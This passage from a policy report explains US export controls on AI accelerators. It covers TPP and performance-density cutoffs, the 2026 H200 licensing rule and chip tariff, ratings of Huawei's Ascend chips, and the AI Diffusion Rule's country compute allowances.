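An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It may test a representative sample it chooses from each batch. It must confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package are no higher than the figures in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until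 it finds another.

Testing makes BIS less reliant on the manufacturer's declaration, but TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs rarely reach. A chip that runs faster than its declared speed shows that the declaration is wrong, but the declaration may still be too low even if the chip runs slower. The laboratory would therefore also need to check how many cores are active and how fast the clock can go. The MI325X would need a precise check, because a clock speed half a percent higher would put it over the limit.

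### Why the new limit has no density test

BIS does not say why it left performance density out of the January limits. The density cutoffs in the 2023 tiers exist to keep small pieces of a powerful chip from falling outside the controls. In theory, splitting a chip would also get around the January limits, since a third of a B300 would have a TPP of 20,000 and memory bandwidth of about 2,700 GB/s, below both limits.

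But selling a B300 in pieces would achieve little. Each piece would still fall under 3A090.a, so BIS would see the buyer and the quantity before any were exported. Three pieces would use up as much of an allowance set in aggregate TPP as one whole B300. As a new product, the pieces would have no allowance until Americans bought them.

Of the two named chips, a density limit would also rank the H200, at about 19.4, above the MI325X, at about 8.7, even though the MI325X has a third more TPP and faster memory. Any density limit that admitted the H200 would mainly exclude Blackwell chips such as the B300, which the TPP limit already excludes.

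### The tariff

On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25% tariff on some AI chips entering the United States. It uses TPP and total DRAM bandwidth too, but as two narrow ranges:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The H200 is in the first range and the MI325X is in the second. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are imported and then re-exported. Chips for China have to enter the United States because BIS requires them to be tested there and keeps the presumption of denial for shipments from elsewhere. This lets the government collect money on the sales even though the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

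An exporter can't use the tariff ranges in place of BIS's limits, or vice versa. The H100 and MI300X are below both of BIS's limits, but their memory is too slow for either tariff range. A chip with a TPP of 21,050 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s would be subject to the tariff, but BIS would review a licence application for it with a presumption of denial. Narrow ranges suit a tariff aimed at two known products but would work badly as an export control, since a maker could leave the range by making the chip faster.

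### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to take part of this decision away from BIS. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, would have required sellers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. It also declared a policy of denying licences for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the H200. Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill.

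The SAFE CHIPS Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would make BIS deny licences for 30 months for any chip more advanced than those China could already get. If chips kept improving at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the gap between the best chips and those China could get would grow about 3.4-fold in that time. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would instead give Congress 30 days to review and block individual licences. The committee approved that bill in January 2026.

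Putting a cutoff into law would stop an administration from raising it as part of a trade deal. But chips would keep improving, and only another act of Congress could change the cutoff. Mast's approach allows more judgement, though legislators would have to assess particular buyers, a job BIS has specialists for.

### The case for and against selling the H200

BIS said in January that it aimed to protect the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and lobbied for the sales, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the country. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) contrasts his view with that of China hawks, who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power and preserve the American lead.

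Critics object partly to the size of the change. An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, and Chinese factories supply far fewer AI chips than Nvidia does, so large imports could greatly increase the computing power available to Chinese developers. Critics are also concerned about the buyers. Mast published the licence records on 19 November 2026, and in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) the House Foreign Affairs Committee complains that BIS approved sales to firms the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

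Nvidia replied that its limited shipments were legal and authorised, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). BIS pointed to the extra security conditions in the January rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proper restrictions were in place. How carefully BIS applied those conditions is in dispute. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

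### Licences and deliveries in late 2026

According to the records, by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Under the 50% cap, Nvidia and AMD could export all the approved chips only if American customers had received about 1.76 million of the same models. The approvals came from 21 applications, so the number of licences is a poor measure of the volume of chips.

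Far fewer chips reached Chinese users. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, also had to approve imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries in August and reported that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

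On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. It also reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

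The last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales or the estimate is too high.

Kress did not explain the halt. Nvidia later said it had stopped despite having approvals. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced no change to the January limits in its summary of the November 2026 rule, which deals mainly with remote access and diversion through other countries. An exporter can therefore still apply to send H200s to China, but a licence is of little use while Nvidia isn't shipping them and the Chinese government isn't admitting them in large numbers.

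## Rating Chinese accelerators against the cutoffs

Few H200s reach China, so developers there depend more on Chinese-designed accelerators, above all Huawei's Ascend series. No American company exports these chips, but the cutoffs in 3A090 still help determine whether a factory outside China may make a Chinese design and whether a company that uses the chip risks a US penalty. American officials can also use the cutoffs to compare an Ascend with the Nvidia chip that a seller wants to ship to China.

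### When US rules cover a Chinese chip

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains how the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology, applies to Chinese chip designs. BIS considers it likely that the designers used American software, the factories used equipment based on American technology, or both. If a chip meets the parameters of 3A090, the designer probably needs a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory needs one to send back the chips, even if both are in China.

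A design outside both tiers should avoid these two requirements, so a Chinese company has a reason to limit its chip's TPP and density. Huawei gains much less from doing so because it is on BIS's Entity List of restricted companies, and those restrictions depend on who takes part in the transaction rather than on the chip's speed.

A foreign manufacturer must also presume that an advanced logic chip is in the upper tier, and BIS changed how that presumption can be overcome twice in 2026. In April, it moved a deadline in the relevant note from 13 April to 31 December, according to the Federal Register. The November rule then sharply cut back a fast route through approved packaging companies, according to 이 (2026) in the South Korean Electronic Times report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies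 in third countries, but the change may also hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packagers. Morrison Foerster notes that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies to destinations worldwide.

### The May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

BIS issued the guidance on 13 May 2025 and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of the chips it covers. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, finance, transport, service or use an item subject to US export rules if they know of a violation connected with it. BIS presumes the prohibition applies to these chips because their design and production probably required licences. Anyone who uses the chips without those licences risks fines, loss of export privileges or imprisonment.

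The three names are only examples. The guidance covers any chip that meets the parameters of 3A090 and comes from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A company that wants to use an accelerator from another Chinese designer, such as Cambricon or Biren, therefore has to work out the chip's rating itself. If the chip is in either tier, BIS advises the company to confirm with its supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the factory's delivery of the chips. Few suppliers of Chinese accelerators are likely to be able to show this.

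BIS makes an exception for anyone who obtains such a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example by destructive testing. Teardown companies can therefore keep measuring Chinese dies.

The guidance applies to users everywhere, but Chinese companies continue to install Ascends in large numbers. It is more of a deterrent to companies elsewhere that depend on American technology, though Huawei has few chips to offer them anyway. Huawei has shelved its overseas rollout because demand in China exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

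### Rating a chip from incomplete data

Chinese designers often publish less than Nvidia does, so an outsider usually has to work with ranges:

1. Find the chip's dense speed at each precision. If the maker gives only the speed of a whole system, divide it by the number of chips.
2. Calculate the TPP. If sources disagree about the speed, calculate a low and a high value.
3. If the low TPP is 4,800 or more, put the chip in the upper tier. If the high TPP is below 1,600, it is outside both tiers. In either case, the die area makes no difference.
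4. Otherwise, estimate the applicable die area from a teardown or photograph.
5. Divide the low TPP by the largest plausible area, and the high TPP by the smallest, to get the range of densities.
6. If the possible values of TPP and density fall in more than one tier, give all the possible tiers.

Two estimates put the TPP of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, far above the 4,800 cutoff. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives about 300,000 dense TFLOPS at 16 bits for a system of 384 chips, or 781 per chip, which makes the TPP about 12,500. The research group Epoch AI rates the chip at 0.76 of an H100, or about 752 TFLOPS, which makes the TPP about 12,000.

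In its 2026 study of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI estimates that the 910C's two logic dies are about 665 mm² each, or 1,330 mm² in total. If that total is up to 5% too high or too low, the performance density is between 8.6 and 9.9. The two speed estimates differ by only 4%, so more of the uncertainty comes from the area.

The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, has two versions with the same two compute dies. The 950PR is for processing prompts, and the 950DT has faster memory for producing answers. Both reach 1,000 TFLOPS at 8 bits and 2,000 at 4 bits, so their TPP is 8,000 at either precision. The compute dies cover about 800 mm², which gives a performance density of 10. A purported photograph also shows what look like input/output dies. If these use FinFETs, their area also counts and the density is lower. An extra 300 mm², for example, would reduce it to 7.3.

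The 950's rating depends on these being dense speeds, which is how Epoch treats them in its comparisons. If Huawei had doubled them by assuming sparsity, the chip's TPP would be 4,000 and its density at most 5, which would put it in the lower tier.

| Chip | Dense speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Logic die area | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 752 to 781 at 16 bits | 12,000 to 12,500 | about 1,330 mm² | 9.0 to 9.4 | Upper |
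| One die of a 910C | 376 to 391 at 16 bits | 6,000 to 6,250 | about 665 mm² | 9.0 to 9.4 | Upper |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 2,000 at 4 bits | 8,000 | 800 mm² or more | 10 or less | Upper |
| One compute die of a 950 | 1,000 at 4 bits | 4,000 | about 400 mm² | 10 | Upper |
| Ascend 960 (planned) | 4,000 to 7,700 at 4 bits | 16,000 to 31,000 | – | – | Upper |
| Ascend 970 (planned) | 8,000 at 4 bits | 32,000 | – | – | Upper |

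The densities in the table use the central estimates of area. The 970 figures and the lower 960 figures assume that Huawei doubles performance with each generation, as it projects in its published plans.

Huawei presented a faster schedule in September 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) links to a report that the 4-bit speed of one version, the 960PR, will be twice what observers expected. Shilov's article gives 120 million TFLOPS for a cluster of 15,488 chips, or about 7,700 each. If that is a dense 4-bit speed, the TPP is about 31,000. The 960 would then exceed the January 2026 limit of 21,000 for American chips, whereas a TPP of 16,000 is well below it.

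### Packages with two dies

An exporter adds up the TPP of all the dies in a package, so the 910C counts as one chip with a TPP of at least 12,000. BIS's guidance likewise lists the 910C as a single integrated circuit. Counting each die separately would not change the 910C's tier, because half of its TPP still exceeds the 4,800 cutoff.

Half of a 950 has a TPP of only 4,000, but its performance density would still put it in the upper tier. A die with that TPP would need more than 676 mm² of logic to get below the 5.92 cutoff, and this one has about 400 mm².

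The density cutoff also matters for the original Ascend 910 of 2019, which Patel, Xie and colleagues judged to be above the 2023 limits. At a 16-bit speed of 250 TFLOPS, for example, the chip would have a TPP of only 4,000, but it would still be in the upper tier if its logic covered 675 mm² or less.

BIS's guidance places the later 910B in 3A090 but does not give its tier. One die of a 910C may be a rough guide to the 910B, because Epoch lists the 910B with half the 910C's memory. If the 910B's die is about the same size, the chip is in the upper tier at any TPP above about 3,940.

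For chips from other Chinese designers, a reliable speed figure is often enough to rate the chip. A dense speed of 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 600 at 8 bits or 1,200 at 4 bits puts a chip in the upper tier whatever its area. Benchmark results are much less useful. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) describes tests by Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese GPU designer, in which its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics. Memory or software could explain that result, so it does not show that the Tiangai has a higher TPP.

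### Weaker designs and access to TSMC

A Chinese designer that wants to use a foreign factory has the same problem Nvidia had with the H20. To stay outside both tiers, a chip with a single conventional die must have a TPP below 2,400, a fifth of the 910C's.

The practical limit is lower still if the factory has to overcome the presumption about advanced chips by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The best process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch, so 30 billion would fill about 265 mm². A data-centre chip of that size reaches the upper tier at a TPP of 1,600, or 100 TFLOPS at 16 bits. A designer using a foreign process of similar density would therefore be limited to about an eighth of the 910C's speed. An older process would allow a larger die for the same number of transistors.

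Fast memory could still make such a chip useful for running models, as it did with the H20, but a Chinese designer would have more trouble getting it than Nvidia did.

Some companies have got around the limits instead. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) says that Biren evaded the early restrictions on its AI chips. It also says that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced TSMC wafers through the Chinese companies Bitmain and Sophgo. TSMC's weak checks on its end customers made this possible. Huawei did not have to scale down its design, and each die in the resulting 910C has a TPP above 4,800.

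Patel and colleagues considered these wafers a small supply compared with SMIC's production of the 910B, but later reports suggest the supply was much larger. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly obtained 2 million dies from TSMC before TSMC discovered the deception and stopped production. That would be enough for up to a million 910Cs, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's 2025 production of the chip at 653,000. A teardown that Epoch cites also found TSMC dies in the 910C. Much of Huawei's apparent progress in 2025 may therefore reflect a failure to enforce the cutoffs, which makes it weaker evidence of what Chinese factories could make.

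The 950 depends much more on SMIC, which may explain its smaller dies. Epoch gives the example of a process in which 70% of 137 mm² dies work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 18% of 665 mm² dies. Huawei gave up total silicon area to get a higher share of working dies, and the 950's TPP is a third lower than the 910C's.

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, but it may be faster for developers who can use 8-bit floating-point numbers. It processes them at 1,000 TFLOPS, whereas the 910C has no native support for them and runs at about 750 to 780 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers.

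### How close the Ascends are to exportable chips

By TPP alone, the 910C is fairly close to the H200, the Nvidia chip for which BIS has been granting licences. It has 76% to 79% of the H200's TPP and about five times the H20's. Huawei's current chips are also below both January 2026 limits, on TPP and memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 70 GB of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
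| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 17.5 ms |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | 14.6 ms |
| Ascend 910C | 12,000 to 12,500 | about 3,200 GB/s | 21.9 ms |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 GB/s | 43.8 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 GB/s | 17.5 ms |

TPP does not measure how quickly a chip can read a model's weights. The two versions of the 950 have the same TPP, but the 950PR takes two and a half times as long as the 950DT to read them. The H20 reads them as quickly as the 950DT with less than a third of its TPP.

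Huawei can also connect more chips than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips. SemiAnalysis considers the system arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia's and AMD's systems at the time, though the chip itself is a generation behind. At 16 bits, the system reaches 300,000 TFLOPS, compared with 180,000 for a rack of 72 B300s. The gap is much smaller in TPP, at about 4.8 million to 4.3 million, because the B300's TPP is based on its faster 4-bit arithmetic.

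The Atlas 950 system, due in late 2026, is supposed to connect up to 8,192 chips. Epoch cautions that Huawei's figure of 1,000 GB/s per chip is how fast a chip can send data into the shared network. Two distant chips may exchange data much more slowly, because their traffic passes through several layers of switches. The system's performance will depend on whether the software can keep most communication between neighbouring chips.

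Huawei is furthest behind in output. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. After adjusting for performance, Epoch puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. It bases this adjustment on 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for the 910C. The gap would be wider in TPP as BIS defines it, because Nvidia's newest chips have their highest TPP at 4 bits.

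Memory is the main constraint on production. Epoch expects half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to be 950PRs, which appear to use slower memory that Chinese companies can make in volume. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million would contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while others would use stockpiled or smuggled supplies. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

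The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's overall estimate, under which a hundredfold increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia's current output. It is closer to Epoch's estimate of a nearly 200-fold gap in 2026 when counting only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Both organisations find a large gap, but its size depends heavily on whether one counts foreign memory.

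Software widens the gap in practice. Epoch reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that it intends to run models on them and has no current plans to use them for training. The order would take half of the 320,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so it depends on Huawei's production capacity.

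Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, although they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. The software gap could narrow, because Chinese laboratories that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to fix the problems. Better software would not change a chip's TPP, but it can greatly increase output on the same hardware. Epoch notes that changing the serving software on one Nvidia system raised output per chip almost fivefold, from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second.

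CSIS argues from Huawei's progress that Chinese companies can meet domestic needs with products nearly as good as Western ones, and that export controls offer only short-term relief. Epoch agrees that Huawei is improving but expects its chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia can use denser manufacturing processes as well as larger packages, while Huawei has to rely mainly on packaging.

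For a decision about H200 licences, the number of chips matters more than how similar their ratings are. If Chinese buyers could get all the Ascends they wanted, an imported H200 would mostly replace a Chinese chip. Huawei's decision to keep its chips in China suggests that buyers cannot get enough of them, so most imports would add to China's computing power. The roughly 880,000 H200s and MI325Xs that BIS had approved by May 2026 would have at least as much combined computing power as Epoch expects from Huawei's output for the year.

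### Huawei's Horinger data centre

In November 2026, Epoch applied these ratings in an estimate for Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images to estimate how much computing equipment they could support. They then matched the buildings' opening dates to Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months for delivery and installation.

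They estimated that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were operating there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The 910C's rating accounts for little of that range, since using SemiAnalysis's figure for the chip's speed would raise the total by only about 4%. The number and type of chips in the buildings are much less certain.

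Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that another building will open in early 2028 with about 76,000 Huawei 950DT chips. The building would raise the site's capacity from 104,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents and its power from 216 to 351 megawatts. It would have about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 480 in the existing buildings. Epoch rates the 950DT by its 8-bit speed, so this comparison leaves out its 4-bit speed, which is twice as high.

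## Counting compute in TPP for countries and data centres

In its estimate for Horinger, Epoch rates each chip as a fraction or multiple of an H100 and adds up the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the same method with TPP. In January 2025 it set limits on the total computing power that most countries could buy, though it never enforced them. In November 2026 it set a limit for data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

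### Adding up chips

To find the aggregate TPP of an order, multiply each model's TPP by the number of units and add the results. For example:

- 100 H100s: 100 × 15,825 = 1,582,500
- 20 B300s: 20 × 60,000 = 1,200,000
- 400 L4s: 400 × 1,940 = 776,000

The total TPP of these 520 chips is 3,558,500. Dividing it by the TPP of one H100 gives about 225 H100-equivalents.

The H100's TPP is 15,824 or 15,832, depending on the datasheet speed used. All nine steps in one of BIS's allowance schedules equal 15,825 times a round number of chips, so BIS appears to have used that figure for the H100.

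A server's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,600. However, the January 2025 limits counted only chips in the upper tier, 3A090.a, and products containing them, so a server with only Nvidia L20s would not have counted towards the total.

H100-equivalents based on TPP can differ from Epoch's, which mostly use 8-bit speed. A B300 is equivalent to 3.8 H100s by TPP, because of its high 4-bit speed, but only 2.5 by 8-bit speed. A data centre with 100,000 B300s would therefore have about 379,000 H100-equivalents by TPP and 253,000 by 8-bit speed.

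### The three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 as 90 FR 4544. It required a licence to send upper-tier chips to any country, then treated buyers differently according to where they were:

- **The United States and 18 partners.** These were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies located and headquartered in this group could use a licence exception, with no limit on quantity, if they certified that they would follow certain rules on resale and remote access.
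- **Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China.** BIS kept its presumption of denial.
- **Every other country.** BIS would presume to approve licences until the country reached a fixed allowance of TPP, and would then deny them.

The middle group was very large and included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and 17 members of the European Union, including Poland.

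Each country in it could have 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* similarly converts the allowance to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A country's allowance could rise by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, if its government gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips. BIS left the list of such countries empty when it published the rule.

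### Working out one country's allowance

Suppose BIS had licensed these exports to Poland:

| Chips | TPP of each | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 Nvidia H100s | 15,825 | 316,500,000 |
| 5,000 AMD MI325Xs | 20,918 | 104,590,000 |
| 4,000 Nvidia B300s | 60,000 | 240,000,000 |
| Total | – | 661,090,000 |

Poland would have had 128,910,000 TPP left, enough for about 8,100 more H100s or 2,100 more B300s. The B300s are 14% of the chips in this example but account for 36% of the TPP.

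If the next application had been for 2,500 B300s, or 150 million TPP, it would have exceeded what was left. The rule does not specify whether BIS would have approved the part of the order that was within the limit.

Applicants had to state the aggregate TPP of each item and submit a purchase order. Licences would generally have lasted one year. These conditions would have made it harder for sellers to reserve part of a country's allowance for customers they did not yet have. BIS planned to publish each country's running total on a dashboard.

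The allowance applied to the installed base, so a chip that broke or left the country would no longer count. But BIS planned to calculate each country's total from the licences it had granted, and a licence does not show when a chip fails. The rule was also inconsistent about the period it covered. Its introduction refers at one point to licences granted "in a given calendar year", while the regulation says BIS would count them cumulatively from 2025.

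### Small orders

An exporter could sell a buyer up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. BIS considered this well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training compute at which the same rule began to control a model's weights.

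The limit covered purchases from all sellers combined, and the regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not exceed it by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit. The exporter had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) and could not sell through a distributor.

These orders would not have reduced the country's allowance, because BIS planned to count only the chips it licensed. Ten unrelated companies that each bought the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have received 807 million TPP, more than the country's entire allowance. That would be a serious gap if the aim were to limit a country's total computing power, but it matters less if the aim is to prevent very large clusters, since the companies would have to pool their chips to build one.

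### Approved data-centre operators

Companies that wanted more compute could apply to become validated end users, a status for operators that met BIS's conditions on physical security, cybersecurity, staff and military ties. An operator also had to show that it did not depend on advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, which would have ruled out relying on Huawei's Ascend chips.

A national validated end user received a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved it. The allowance started at 633 million TPP, or 40,000 H100-equivalents, in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by 20,000 H100-equivalents a quarter until early 2026, and then by 50,000 a quarter. It reached 5.064 billion TPP, or 320,000 H100-equivalents, at the start of 2027. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also gives the final figure as 320,000 advanced GPUs.

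BIS said it based this schedule on the size and likely growth of the clusters needed to train the largest models. It meant each step to be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed for the most advanced model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips licensed to an ordinary company would count against the host country's allowance, but a company approved by the bureau would get its own separate allowance. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with a full allowance, so the country's allowance of 790 million TPP did not limit the total computing power it could host.

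Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of its 18 partners could become universal validated end users instead. BIS limited where they could put their computing power, in percentages of each company's own aggregate TPP:

- no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 partners;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

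An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Poland. That is more than Poland's own allowance, and the company's limit would have risen as it bought more chips elsewhere.

### Why BIS might have chosen TPP

BIS does not explain in the rule why it set the allowances in TPP instead of numbers of chips or dollars. It most likely wanted to limit the computing available for training. It called the number of operations used in training a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and TPP is the closest to that number among the measures exporters already had to calculate for each chip.

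A limit on the number of chips would have been simpler to check but would have encouraged buyers to choose the most powerful models. Fifty thousand A100s have an aggregate TPP of about 250 million, while the same number of B300s have an aggregate TPP of 3 billion.

A spending limit would have allowed more computing power every year as chips delivered more performance per dollar. BIS would also have had to decide how much of a server's price was for its chips, and sellers could have shifted part of that amount to networking or services.

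A TPP limit keeps the allowance the same size even if prices or chip designs change, but this creates two problems.

### A fixed allowance and growing models

The middle group's allowance did not grow between 2025 and 2027, although BIS expected clusters to grow quickly. In the first quarter of 2025, a country's allowance was 25% larger than a single approved operator's. By 2027, it would have been less than a sixth of the operator's.

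BIS's forecast also seems to have been too low. Epoch's figures for Horinger imply that Colossus 2 had well over a million H100-equivalents in November 2026. BIS's allowance for an approved operator was supposed to be a year behind the largest training clusters, but it was only 270,000 for that quarter. A country's whole allowance would have been about 4% of Colossus 2. The comparison is rough, because Epoch does not use TPP and a data centre may not use all its chips to train one model.

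BIS partly intended the gap. It wanted buyers in the middle group to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier", and operators to accept its security conditions in return for larger allowances. The country allowance was still large in absolute terms. A single cluster of all 49,900 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months at 40% of peak speed. Better training methods would also have let developers get more from the same chips, even as they fell further behind the largest clusters.

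### How low-precision speeds use up the allowance

The other problem is that newer chips use up the allowance faster than their speed at 8 or 16 bits would suggest. This table gives the number of each chip that fits within the two limits:

| Chip | TPP | Small-order limit (26.9 million a year) | Country allowance (790 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 5,388 | about 158,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,825 | 1,699 | about 49,900 |
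| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 1,285 | about 37,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 448 | about 13,200 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 192 | about 5,600 |

At 16 bits, 13,200 B300s have a combined peak speed of about 33 million TFLOPS, compared with 49 million for 49,900 H100s. A country that used its allowance for B300s instead of H100s would therefore have had a third less computing power at both 16 and 8 bits. It would have had more only for work that could use 4-bit numbers, where the B300s would be twice as fast as the H100s are at 8 bits.

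A country whose developers trained at 16 or 8 bits therefore had a reason to buy older chips, even though these chips would need more electricity and space for the same work. The best choice within the allowance might have been the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

### From announcement to rescission

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Industry and several of America's partners protested. In February, Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, called the rule a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that had replaced simple restrictions on China and a few other countries. He noted that it determined how many chips a country could import, where companies could install them and how they had to secure them.

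The new Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, and no country's allowance took effect in practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements due to take effect on 15 May, and promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it.

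The formal rescission took another 18 months. In the meantime, BIS had suspended only the destination-based controls, so the older licence requirement for companies from D:5 countries and Macau remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The rescission took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the quotas. Morrison Foerster identifies an exception for manufacturing as one of the surviving parts of the rule. This exception lets exporters send chips to private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries to develop, produce or store controlled products, but not to train AI models.

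The AI Diffusion Rule also added aggregate TPP to the notification route. If the chips were for a cluster, the exporter had to state the TPP the cluster would have when complete. Reviewers would consider this along with the buyer's military ties and whether the chip had a TPP above 2,800 or memory bandwidth above 1,000 GB/s. BIS did not say which answers would lead to a refusal. Section 740.8(c) may no longer require this information.

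### The limit on remote access

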